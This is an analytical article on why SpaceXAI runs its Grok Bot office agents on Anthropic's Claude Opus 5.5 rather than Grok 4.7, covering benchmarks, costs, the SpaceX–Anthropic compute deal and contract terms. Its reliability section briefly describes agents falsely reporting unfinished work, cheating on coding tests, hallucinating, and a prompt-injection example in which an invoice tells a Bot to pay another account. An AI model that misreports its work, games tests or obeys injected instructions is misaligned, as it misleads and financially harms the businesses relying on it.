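Opus 5.5 came out a day too late for this table. Fable 5.1 is a rough guide to it, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) puts the new model at Fable 5.1's level "on most work". Anthropic's technical report on Opus 5.5, the *System Card* (2026), says the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026) reports the same for important tests of agents. Because this comparison relies on Anthropic's claims, and "most work" allows for exceptions, small differences in the table are weak evidence about Opus 5.5.

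### Office work

AA Briefcase and GDPval are the benchmarks closest to what a Bot does. In AA Briefcase, a model spends hours on an office job, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis grades the result against a checklist and also on its presentation and analysis. GDPval uses Elo ratings, in which a model gains points when a grader prefers its work to another model's.

The differences on GDPval and AA Briefcase are small. Fable 5.1 leads by 40 Elo points on GDPval, which means a grader would prefer its work about 56% of the time. If AA Briefcase scores work the same way, a grader would prefer the leading model's work there about 53% of the time. A customer with a single set of invoices would be unlikely to notice either difference.

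According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5 and scored only two points lower on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. Sonnet 5.5 came out on September 28, nine days before Musk's announcement. A company that mainly wanted an inexpensive Claude for routine office work might have picked it. Choosing Opus better fits Musk's stated aim of the best outcome, although SpaceXAI may have chosen Opus 5.5 before Sonnet 5.5 was available.

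Legal work is the best argument for keeping Grok. Grok 4.7 completed 19.6 percent of the tasks in the Harvey test, almost three times Fable 5.1's share. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) treats this as a weakness because a customer would need about five attempts for each success, but by the same arithmetic Fable 5.1 would need about fifteen. Unless Opus 5.5 is much better than Fable 5.1 at law, a policy of using the best model for "any given task" should assign legal work to Grok, which is hard to reconcile with Lauren's statement that all Bots run on Opus 5.5.

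### Coding and computer use

Claude's lead is larger in technical work. Terminal-Bench measures the share of jobs a model completes on a computer it controls by typed commands. Fable 5.1 completed 57.9 percent and Grok 4.7 completed 38.0 percent. Anthropic reports 70.6 percent for Sonnet 5.5 on the same version of the test. SpaceXAI and Anthropic may have used different harnesses, which can change a score, but that is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 30 points between Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

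Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.7 by 5.5 points on CursorBench, even though Cursor created the test and helped train Grok 4.7. The two models scored nearly the same on DeepSWE, another coding test.

At least one coding test included both Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs, and the testers then checked the results with hidden tests. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of 100 tasks. Grok 4.7 beat them on "some", which is too vague to show the size of the gap.

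In these results, Claude's lead seems biggest in long technical jobs, but Bots hand much of their coding to cloud agents, which don't have to run on Claude. If Lauren is right, SpaceXAI made Claude the standard model for Bots' office work, where the measured difference is smallest.

Computer use might explain this. A Bot working through a browser must read a screenshot correctly and click in the right place. None of the eight tests in SpaceXAI's announcement measures that. Anthropic says in the system card that Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 in computer use.

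SpaceXAI has also published little about how well its models read images. *Grok 4.7 Handled 20% of Cyber Week AI Orders* (Voss, 2026) found that the company's latest published scores for reading charts and documents were for Grok-1.5V, a model from April 2024. That model correctly answered 85.6 percent of the questions in DocVQA, a test on scanned documents. Grok 4.7 is probably far better, but a buyer who wants a Bot to read invoices can't tell by how much.

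### Small differences over many steps

A Bot's job can take a hundred steps, and one uncorrected mistake may spoil the result. Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. For a model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time, the chance is about 13 percent. Someone asking single questions would hardly notice a difference of one percentage point, but over 100 steps it makes the better model almost three times as likely to succeed.

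The same calculation can be reversed to estimate per-step success rates from the overall scores. If every Terminal-Bench job took 100 steps, Grok 4.7's score would correspond to a success rate of about 99.0 percent per step and Fable 5.1's to about 99.5 percent. That difference of half a percentage point per step would be enough to produce the 20-point gap between their scores.

Errors do less damage in real jobs, because models correct some of them. If the 98 percent model found and fixed three quarters of its errors, only one step in 200 would stay wrong. It would complete about 61 percent of the jobs, more than a 99 percent model that fixed none of its errors. SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7 checks its own work more carefully, which would matter a good deal if true.

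Errors also tend to cluster. A Bot that misreads one supplier's invoice will probably misread that supplier's next invoice too, while completing jobs for other suppliers without errors. At the same average error rate, clustering leaves more jobs free of mistakes than the simple multiplication predicts.

### Independent rankings

Artificial Analysis combines ten tests into its Intelligence Index, the most widely quoted ranking of language models. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reported that the firm ranked Opus 5.5 first within two days of its release. Blake's *Claude Opus 5.5 Tops AI Index With Score of 58* (2026) reported that it was still first among 132 models on November 10. Grok 4.7 is on the same index, so it ranked lower.

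The index is only a loose guide to how well a model would run Bot. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns a quarter of the score to two sets of general questions, which have little to do with operating an accounting program. Because the index is an average, a two-point lead also doesn't mean a model's success rate is two percentage points higher at each step. The lead might come entirely from the general questions, or from long tasks where small differences multiply.

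Vals AI, another testing firm, focuses on economically valuable tasks in fields such as finance and software. Its *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* gave Grok 4.7 54.95 percent on October 6, the day before Musk's announcement. Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.04 percent. That result doesn't show how well Opus 5.5 performs, but it puts one of Anthropic's less expensive models 12 points ahead of the model SpaceXAI called its most powerful. Google, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Xiaomi also had models ahead of Grok 4.7, so SpaceXAI had more than one supplier to choose from if it wanted a stronger model.

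### The case for Grok

The two companies had looked much closer in August. Axios reported that Grok 4.6 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. On long office jobs, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it level with Fable 5 but behind the family of Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5's predecessor. Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 tied for first place with 59 points on the firm's Agentic Index, which covers tool use and multi-step work. Musk shared that result on X, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). The Standard reported that Cognition, which makes coding agents, also placed Grok 4.6 only slightly behind Opus 5.

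Grok 4.6 also finished long office jobs in about 53 turns on average, compared with about 103 for Opus 5 at its maximum setting, and it read a quarter as many tokens. Artificial Analysis noted that this gave Grok a cost advantage well beyond its lower price per token. Taking fewer turns also leaves fewer chances to make a mistake. Under the simple assumptions above, a model that gets 98 percent of its steps right and needs 53 of them succeeds 34 percent of the time, while one that gets 99 percent right but needs 103 steps succeeds 36 percent of the time. Grok could therefore have been noticeably worse at each step and still have finished about as many jobs.

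These results make it harder to explain SpaceXAI's choice by quality alone. Customers' records show Grok Bot using Opus 5 around September 1, less than two weeks after Musk celebrated the tie. SpaceXAI may have seen a difference in the Bots' own work that the indexes did not show. It may also have had a reason other than quality.

August results on the Intelligence Index can't be compared directly with later ones because Artificial Analysis revised the index twice in the first week of September. The second revision replaced a banking test and moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Grok 4.6 completed only 20.3 percent of Terminal-Bench 4.0 in SpaceXAI's own table, so it might not have kept its August position after the revision.

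Grok 4.7 was less efficient than Grok 4.6. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) reported that it wrote about twice as many tokens as its predecessor in Artificial Analysis's tests, although Musk had forecast that it would use tokens more efficiently, according to The Standard. Each task cost about 47 percent more at the default setting, and $3.74 at the highest setting. Anthropic says that typical work at ordinary settings costs 40 percent less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, but Digital Matters found that Opus 5.5 costs more at maximum effort.

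### Reliability

A capable agent is of little use to an office if it reports work that it hasn't done. A Bot that cheated might report that two invoices matched when it hadn't opened the purchase orders. A Bot that admitted it had failed would do less harm, because the customer would know to check. When SpaceXAI announced Grok 4.7, it did not report how often the model cheats in this way.

Cheating can also inflate a model's scores if the testers miss it. On some coding tasks in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, an agent that looks up the solution by prohibited means gets zero, even if its program works. SpaceXAI's announcement doesn't mention any such check on the scores.

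Artificial Analysis also tests whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. In its set of 3,000 factual questions, Grok 4.7 answered 47 percent correctly and had a hallucination rate of 29 percent, Cross reported. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of those it doesn't get right. Grok 4.7 therefore gave a wrong answer to about 15 percent of all the questions and declined most of the others it couldn't answer. Declining is better for bookkeeping, since a Bot can stop and ask.

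Anthropic's evidence on the reliability of Opus 5.5 comes mostly from its own behavioural audit, which covered roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios, according to Franzen. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far and was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond what the user had allowed. Both behaviours matter for an agent logged in to a company's accounts.

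The company also found Opus 5.5 more resistant than Opus 5 to *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an invoice could contain a line telling the Bot to pay a different bank account. But the system card also reports that, in tests of agents without Anthropic's usual additional safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated.

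SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.7 the strongest model it has tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to get around its rules. On HackerBench, SpaceXAI's test of risky requests about hacking, the model let through only 3.3 percent. These claims concern how the model handles dangerous customers, and are little evidence of whether it does an ordinary customer's work honestly. SpaceXAI and Anthropic each chose their own tests, so their claims can't show which model is safer.

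### Newer models and tests inside Grok Bot

Newer Grok models do not appear to have changed the comparison. Voss still treated Grok 4.7 as the current model on November 30, and the scientific coding test that EconoTimes reported a day later also used it. Musk reportedly told staff in November that SpaceX was falling behind, which is consistent with no Grok model having caught up.

A trial of both models inside Grok Bot, on the jobs customers give it, would be far better evidence than any general ranking. SpaceXAI's announcement of Grok 4.7 includes no such trial, nor any scores comparing it with even Grok 4.6 inside the app. The staff members who praised Opus 5.5 gave no scores either. SpaceXAI must have some basis for choosing between the models, and it could have compared how often customers corrected a Bot or abandoned a job.

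Such a trial would also have to use the settings customers get. The scores in SpaceXAI's table come almost entirely from the models' highest effort settings, at which they use the most tokens on a problem. In zayadur's September records, Grok Bot was running Opus 5 at a low setting and Grok 4.6 at a high one. If SpaceXAI still runs Claude at a lower setting than Grok, Claude's lead inside the app could be smaller than its lead in the published tests.

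## What the arrangement costs and earns each company

Running a Bot on Claude probably costs SpaceXAI several times as much as running it on a Grok model, so it probably didn't choose Claude to save money. SpaceXAI probably loses money on customers who use their Bots heavily. Anthropic appears to have paid SpaceX about $5 billion for computing power in the third quarter of 2026, more than SpaceXAI would pay for Claude in several years at Grok Bot's present size.

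### What one job costs

An aggregator's margin is what its customers pay minus what its model suppliers charge. SpaceXAI has to pay for the Bots' cloud computers and customer support out of that margin.

华尔街见闻 reports that Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Grok 4.6 reportedly costs $2 and $6. At those prices, a job in which the model reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000, slightly more than the thirty-step job described earlier, would cost $3.00 with Opus 5.5 and $1.30 with Grok 4.6.

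| Model | Reading | Writing | Total | Total with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.56 |
| Grok 4.6 | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.30 | $0.58 |

Caching discounts text that the model has just processed, which is most of what an agent sends. The last column assumes that four fifths of the text the model reads is repeated and costs a tenth of the normal price. These figures are illustrative, not SpaceXAI's terms. Caching cuts both bills by about half, but Claude still costs more because the discount doesn't apply to the text it writes, for which its price is more than three times Grok's.

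The gap is smaller with Grok 4.7, which cost about 47 percent more per task than Grok 4.6 in Artificial Analysis's tests. At that rate, this job would cost about $1.91 without caching. Claude has also become cheaper. Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40 percent less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, so a job that now costs $3.00 would have cost about $5.00 in early September, when Grok Bot was using Opus 5. The saving became available two weeks before Musk's announcement and may have made it easier to give Claude more of the work.

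SpaceXAI may pay less than the list price. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been offering business customers cheaper tokens if they commit to a minimum spend over several years. Cursor buys enough Claude to be an obvious candidate for such a contract. If it has one and its programmers have been moving to Grok models, Bots could use up Claude tokens that Cursor has to pay for anyway. Neither company has disclosed a discount or a minimum.

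The price of a Grok model, on the other hand, overstates what SpaceXAI spends to run one, because it includes a profit that SpaceXAI would be paying to itself. Anthropic's accounts give an idea of how large that profit can be. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.28 billion, or about 15 cents per dollar. If SpaceXAI's costs were the same share of its prices, the Grok 4.7 job would cost it less than 30 cents, against $3.00 for Claude at list price. The real share could be quite different, since SpaceXAI has fewer customers to keep its chips busy. But a company that owned an equally good model would need a strong reason to pay this much more for a competitor's.

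### Who pays for Claude

Anthropic charges for each token, while a Grok Bot subscriber pays a fixed sum, starting at $30 a month. A subscriber on the $30 plan who gives a Bot one job of this size every working day would cost SpaceXAI about $66 a month at Opus 5.5's list price, or $34 with the caching assumed above. The weekly allowances limit the loss on that customer, but SpaceXAI would have to make it up from subscribers who hardly use their Bots.

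The $200 plan carries the largest risk because it allows twelve times as much work as the $30 plan. The $200 covers the models for a customer who uses the whole allowance only if the $30 plan's allowance costs SpaceXAI $16.67 a month or less. That amount would pay for five Claude jobs at list price, or ten with caching.

The allowances seem to have been more generous than that in September. The customer who reported 52 million Claude Opus tokens had used only 38 percent of a week's allowance. Even if Claude had only read those tokens, and Anthropic had charged a tenth of today's Opus 5.5 price, they would have cost about $21. At that rate, using the full allowance every week would cost about $240 a month, more than the top plan brings in. This is a rough estimate for one heavy user, not the average subscriber. The customer didn't name a plan, and SpaceXAI may have changed the allowances since.

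Whether Musk pays the whole bill for Claude, as a commenter quoted by 华尔街见闻 said, depends on how SpaceXAI charges for the work. Its earlier rule was to charge by the model used, so an expensive model would use up an allowance faster and customers would bear much of the cost by getting less work done. SpaceXAI now promises a single price per token, which means it bears the extra cost when it picks Claude, unless it has set that price high enough to cover it.

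A single price also gives SpaceXAI a reason to use Claude less, because every job it moves to a Grok model raises its margin, while the customer pays the same and can't see the change. Musk's complaint in November about Grok Bot's costs suggests that the company feels this pressure. It probably subsidises its heaviest users, but it hasn't published figures showing whether Grok Bot as a whole loses money.

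SpaceXAI has an advantage over an ordinary reseller. 华尔街见闻 reports that Bots can search and monitor X without the fees that outside developers pay for its data. This access costs SpaceX little because it owns X, and customers who buy Claude directly from Anthropic don't get it.

### Cursor's existing business

SpaceX bought a company that already made money this way. Cursor charged programmers a subscription that included an allowance for using other companies' models. It was selling access to Claude by January at the latest, when Anthropic cut off the xAI staff who were using Claude through it. Cursor also has its own model, Composer, which competes with its suppliers' models inside the same product.

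xAI had business with Cursor before the purchase as well. Invezz's *anthropic taps spacex ai data center to expand claude capacity* (2026) reported in May that xAI had earlier agreed to provide Cursor with computing resources. Cursor was thus buying computing from one AI company while reselling the models of others.

When SpaceX took over Cursor, it acquired Cursor's supplier agreements and its software for switching between models and billing for them. According to SpaceXAI's documents, Grok Bot relies on those agreements to handle customers' data, so its payments for Claude probably run through Cursor too. For Anthropic, Grok Bot would then be extra business from an existing customer that a competitor now owns.

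The aggregator reading therefore describes Cursor well and Grok Bot fairly well. It explains why SpaceXAI could add Claude so easily, but not why the company made Claude the main model, since an aggregator that also owns a model earns more when customers are content with its own model.

### Musk's change of mind about Anthropic

In February Musk replied to a post by Anthropic with one of his harshest attacks on the company. According to Miranda, he said Claude hated white men, heterosexuals and Chinese people, called this misanthropic and evil, and told Anthropic to fix it. He added that the company had doomed itself to misanthropy by choosing its name.

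Less than three months later, SpaceX was renting a data centre to Anthropic. Musk wrote that he had spent time with Anthropic's team and that "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. He made his approval conditional on Anthropic continuing to examine itself critically.

Both companies also had pressing commercial reasons to make the deal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter, compared with the 10 times it had planned for, Axios reported. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it was limiting customers' use of Claude. SpaceX had a data centre that it couldn't use well for its own models, and it was about to offer shares to investors. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion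 a Month* describes the rent as part of SpaceX's response to a quarterly operating loss of $2.469 billion in its AI business.

### The Colossus agreement

Anthropic announced the deal on May 6 in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, saying it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. The same day, it doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, for paying subscribers and raised the limits for businesses calling Opus models through the API. The announcement gave no price or end date.

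SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later in the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion per month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. Miranda gives the $1.25 billion figure without saying it is monthly. If it were the total for three years, Anthropic would be paying only about $160 per chip per month, which is implausibly low. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) confirms that the figure is monthly.

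Miranda also puts the number of chips at about 325,000, compared with Anthropic's figure of 220,000. The difference may come from the scope of the contract. Anthropic's announcement covered only Colossus 1, while the prospectus covers capacity at both Colossus and Colossus II, and Bloomberg described the deal as expanded. The other roughly 105,000 chips could be in Colossus II, but this isn't in either company's statement.

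The $45 billion total was never guaranteed, because either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the first three months, according to an amended prospectus in June. Under those terms, Anthropic had committed to about six months of payments, or at most $7.5 billion. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, called the arrangement a "ninety-day annuity". Malik (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term because "we might need the compute back at some point".

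The companies have since expanded their compute deal. Anthropic's October prospectus lists a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts two agreements that will together cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either company can give notice to end one agreement from January 2027 and the other from March, so Anthropic could leave both by the end of May. By then it would have paid less than $25 billion of the $120.5 billion, counting from October.

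### Renting out the chips or running Grok on them

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saw the May deal as evidence against the idea that Grok would remain among the best models. In a post that Morningstar quotes, he argued that a company trying to stay at the frontier doesn't give up capacity for training or running models. But SpaceX kept training Grok 5 at Colossus II, although it rented some of that site's capacity to Anthropic too, and it later released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7.

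SpaceX gains by renting a chip to Anthropic and buying Claude for its Bots only if the same chip, running a Grok model, would finish fewer jobs in an hour than the rent pays for. If the rent of $1.25 billion a month covers 325,000 chips, SpaceX earns about $5.30 an hour from each. If it covers only 220,000, SpaceX earns about $7.80. The sample job costs $3.00 on Claude, so an hour's rent from one chip pays for roughly two or three jobs.

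A chip could probably finish more than two jobs an hour, since that rate requires only about 28 tokens a second and a data centre chip serving many customers at once usually generates far more. A discount on Claude would move the threshold in Claude's favour, as would leaving chips idle at night, since Anthropic pays rent around the clock. Still, the rent alone doesn't seem high enough to make buying Claude the cheaper option.

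A shortage of chips is not a convincing explanation either, because SpaceX had far more than it needed to run the Bots on Grok. If each of Grok Bot's 800,000 weekly users gives it five jobs of this size a week, it handles about 24,000 jobs an hour on average. Even if a chip could finish only one job an hour, 24,000 chips would be enough, about a tenth of what SpaceX handed over at Colossus 1. Busy periods would require more, and a sudden rush of new users could cause a temporary shortage.

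### The money in each direction

On the same assumptions, SpaceXAI would pay Anthropic about $52 million a month if Claude did all the work and SpaceXAI paid list price. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because neither company has published it and some jobs are much larger than others.

The rent is easier to estimate. SpaceX's accounts for the third quarter show $5.028 billion from a customer called only "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic on October 29, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's amended prospectus reports $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments in the same quarter, though it doesn't name SpaceX as the seller. The two figures are close enough that Bloomberg's identification is very likely correct.

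Anthropic was therefore paying SpaceX about $1.7 billion a month, about 32 times the estimated payment for Claude. For the two payments to balance, each of Grok Bot's 800,000 users would have to give it about 23 of these jobs a day. Cursor's programmers also use Claude, and their spending would reduce the imbalance by an unknown amount.

This income has sharply improved SpaceX's results. Its AI business took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $2.56 billion in the second, and the company as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion after a small loss, according to *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026). Customer B brought in about two thirds of the AI revenue. The remaining $2.5 billion came from everything else in that business, including Google's rent, X, Cursor and the Grok subscriptions, so Grok Bot can have contributed only part of it.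 SpaceX doesn't report the app's revenue separately.

These figures largely support the infrastructure reading. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argued that the Anthropic deal proved the data centres valuable whether or not anyone wanted Grok, and that now looks right for revenue. But EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that SpaceX invested more than twice as much in AI during the quarter as the AI business took in. The analyst Craig Moffett argued that spending on this scale needs customers outside the technology industry, and SpaceX's filing doesn't show how much revenue comes from them. Selling an office app to ordinary businesses is one way to find such customers, so SpaceX has a reason to want Grok Bot to work well even if its main business is renting out chips.

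None of this shows that the companies agreed to exchange computing power for Claude. Miranda wrote that Musk would take advantage of the computing deal to use Claude, but offered no evidence of a connection. Anthropic announced the deal three months before Grok Bot went on sale, and the announcement doesn't mention supplying Claude to SpaceX. Cursor could already buy Claude without renting anything to Anthropic. Still, the rent may well have made both companies more willing to do business.

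### What each company would lose

SpaceX would suffer most if Anthropic stopped renting. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, Customer B's share of SpaceX's revenue rose from 19.5 percent in the second quarter to 34.5 percent in the third. Without that customer, and with the same costs, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $2.2 billion instead of a profit. Computing power is scarce, so SpaceX could look for other tenants, but filling so much capacity at the same rent might take time.

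Anthropic has reasons to end its SpaceX agreements. It told investors that its short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. The higher cost helped push its computing spending from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents, and it made an operating loss of $567 million. It plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity in data centres fitted out for its own use. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first.

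Anthropic can't easily give up SpaceX's chips yet. The $5.0 billion was about half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, though it bought less than half of the capacity because the price was high. Much of the capacity that would replace the chips depends on partners who still need financing, buildings or permits. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion in such conditional or terminable commitments after September 2027, months after SpaceX could end its agreements. If SpaceX took its chips back next spring, Anthropic might have to limit its customers again, as it did before the deal. Having more cash wouldn't solve that problem quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and still expects it to need more computing than the roughly $800 billion worth it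 has committed to buy.

The Claude contract matters much less to Anthropic's finances. The estimated $52 million a month would be less than 1 percent of its third-quarter revenue, though Anthropic probably keeps most of that money after paying to run the model. Losing Cursor's programmers as well would hurt more. Withholding Claude from a competitor could protect a little of Anthropic's business, but its largest short-term supplier of computing capacity might respond by cutting off capacity worth far more.

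SpaceXAI could more easily stop buying Claude. Kahn reports that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. SpaceXAI also doesn't let Bot users choose a model. It would save money on every job it moved to Grok 4.7, but the results on some of those jobs would be worse, and it would have to judge how many subscribers would notice and leave.

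## What Anthropic's terms say about customers that compete with it

Anthropic's standard contract forbids SpaceXAI from training Grok models on Claude's answers. It probably allows SpaceXAI to run Claude inside Grok Bot and charge for the app, though the wording is ambiguous. But the standard contract may not apply, since Cursor has probably negotiated its own. No contract between SpaceXAI and Anthropic for this use is publicly known, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Grok Bot.

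### The ban on competing products

Businesses that use Claude through the API accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* unless they have agreed to other terms. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, captured a version dated June 17, 2025 on October 21, 2026, and has recorded no change since it began monitoring them. The copy on Anthropic's website on November 23 is undated but very probably the same version.

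Under section D.4, a customer may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models and reselling the Services, except where Anthropic has "expressly approved" it. Customers also may not help anyone else do these things.

The resale example is newer than the rest. Anthropic's January 2024 terms mentioned only training, and its terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud used the same wording (Anthropic, 2024). The exception for approval was already in the January 2024 terms, so it can't apply only to resale. Anthropic could presumably approve a competing product, or even the training of a competing model.

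Anthropic's terms don't define "competing", which could mean competing with Claude as a model or with anything Anthropic sells, including its programming tool, Claude Code. The two examples don't settle this, because another clause says that "including" doesn't limit what comes before it. Courts often read an unclear clause against the company that wrote it, but the terms rule that out by treating neither side as the author. American customers must take disputes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, and arbitrators' decisions usually stay private. No lawyer appears to have published an analysis of how the clause applies to Grok Bot.

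The clause restricts how any customer uses Claude, so SpaceXAI doesn't break it simply by training Grok models. Cursor is the best precedent. According to *8/14*, mtslive's newsletter issue on the SpaceX purchase, Cursor relied heavily on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while both companies were developing competing coding tools. Cursor released its own model, Composer, in October 2025 and kept selling Claude. By May 2026, Fortune (2026) was listing Cursor among Claude Code's competitors.

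Anthropic therefore either reads its ban narrowly or gave Cursor approval. That history wouldn't protect SpaceXAI in a dispute, because under the terms Anthropic doesn't lose a right by waiting to use it.

### Four uses of Claude

The result depends on what SpaceXAI does with the model.

| Use of Claude | Narrow reading of "competing product" | Broad reading | Which the wording favours |
|---|---|---|---|
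| Running it inside Grok Bot | Permits it, because the app is no substitute for Claude | Forbids it, because the app competes with Anthropic's own agents | Narrow, but not clearly |
| Charging customers for that use | Permits it, unless SpaceXAI sells plain access to Claude | Forbids it, because customers pay SpaceXAI for Claude's work | Narrow |
| Writing SpaceXAI's software | Forbids it only for software that goes into making Grok models | Also forbids it for Grok Bot's own software | Broad |
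| Training Grok models on its answers | Forbids calling Claude for that purpose | Also forbids reusing answers that SpaceXAI obtained for customers | Broad |

For Grok Bot, the main argument for the narrow reading is that the first section of the terms allows customers to use Claude "to power products and services" for their own customers. Claude can write, program and do office work, so almost any product that runs on it overlaps with something Anthropic sells. If every overlap broke the contract, the permission would allow very little.

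However, the permission is "subject to these Terms", so the ban takes priority where the two conflict, and the ban covers products as well as models. A general-purpose agent that launches coding agents is also much closer to Anthropic's business than an app that drafts letters for dentists. An arbitrator could find against SpaceXAI on this point on a plain reading of the terms.

Charging for the app is easier to defend. Businesses that build on Claude normally charge for their products, but Anthropic forbids them to resell "the Services", meaning API keys and its other offerings. Grok Bot subscribers pay for finished work, a cloud computer and the Bot's memory. They get no API key and can't ask for Claude. SpaceXAI comes closer to resale when it bills by the token for work beyond the weekly allowance. Cursor comes closer still, because the programmers who use it can pick Claude Opus from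 a menu.

This matters for the theory that SpaceXAI is becoming an aggregator, because the more its business consists of selling a choice of other companies' models, the more it needs Anthropic's express approval, which an ordinary app maker could probably do without.

The third use fits the wording of the ban quite well, even though it looks harmless. An engineer who asks Claude for the program that trains the next Grok model is clearly using it to build a competing product, while one who asks for payroll software is not. Grok Bot's own code falls between these cases. In Akshaya's story, a Bot running on Opus 5.5 wrote the specification for a new feature, apparently for SpaceXAI's own product. If Grok Bot competes with Anthropic, Claude was helping to build a competing product. The wording would let Anthropic try to enforce the ban against every customer whose product overlaps with its own,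 though doing so would be awkward.

Anthropic agrees that customers own Claude's outputs, but that would give SpaceXAI only a weak argument that it may train models on them. Anthropic transfers its rights in the outputs only if the customer complies with the terms, and a company can promise not to use its own property in a certain way.

A stronger argument for SpaceXAI is that the clause bans *accessing* Claude in order to train a competing model, whereas the Bot called Claude for another purpose, such as checking invoices. The clause doesn't mention reusing old answers. But this defence would hold only until the company began routinely saving answers for training, because every new call to Claude would then serve both purposes.

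To follow Musk's rule of using the best model for each task, SpaceXAI has to run Claude and Grok on the same jobs and compare them. It might also train a small model to choose between them, using records of which one succeeded. The small model would not replace Claude, so the terms permit it under the narrow reading. They might not under the broad reading, because the model would improve a competing app.

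### How quickly Anthropic could withdraw Claude

Under its standard terms, Anthropic can end a customer's contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so it could stop supplying Claude without proving that Grok Bot competes with it. A customer can leave immediately. If Anthropic thinks the customer has committed a serious breach, it must also give 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach.

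Anthropic can suspend access faster than that if it reasonably believes the customer is breaking the ban on competing products, though it must make reasonable efforts to give written notice. It may also suspend a customer if serving that customer would become materially more expensive. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension. If a suspension stopped a Grok Bot subscriber's month-end accounts halfway, the subscriber would have to complain to SpaceXAI, which would have no claim against Anthropic.

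The dispute over "competing product" therefore mainly affects how much time SpaceXAI gets to move its Bots to another model. It gets a month if the narrow reading is right, but may get hardly any time if the broad one is.

Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice. It could add that general-purpose agents count as competing products, and the new rule would apply to everything SpaceXAI did from then on. Anthropic can also raise its published prices on the same notice. The agreements under which Anthropic rents SpaceX's chips have a 90-day notice period, so Anthropic would have three times as long to replace the chips as SpaceXAI, on standard terms, would have to replace Claude.

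### Why the standard terms may not decide the matter

A company that builds a product with hundreds of thousands of paying users on one supplier would normally want better protection than this, and the standard terms allow it to negotiate. Anthropic and a customer can agree on different prices, and they can change anything else in a document that both sign. Approval for a competing product doesn't need a signed document. Communications under the contract must be in writing, but email counts, so a short email from Anthropic could settle whether Grok Bot may use Claude.

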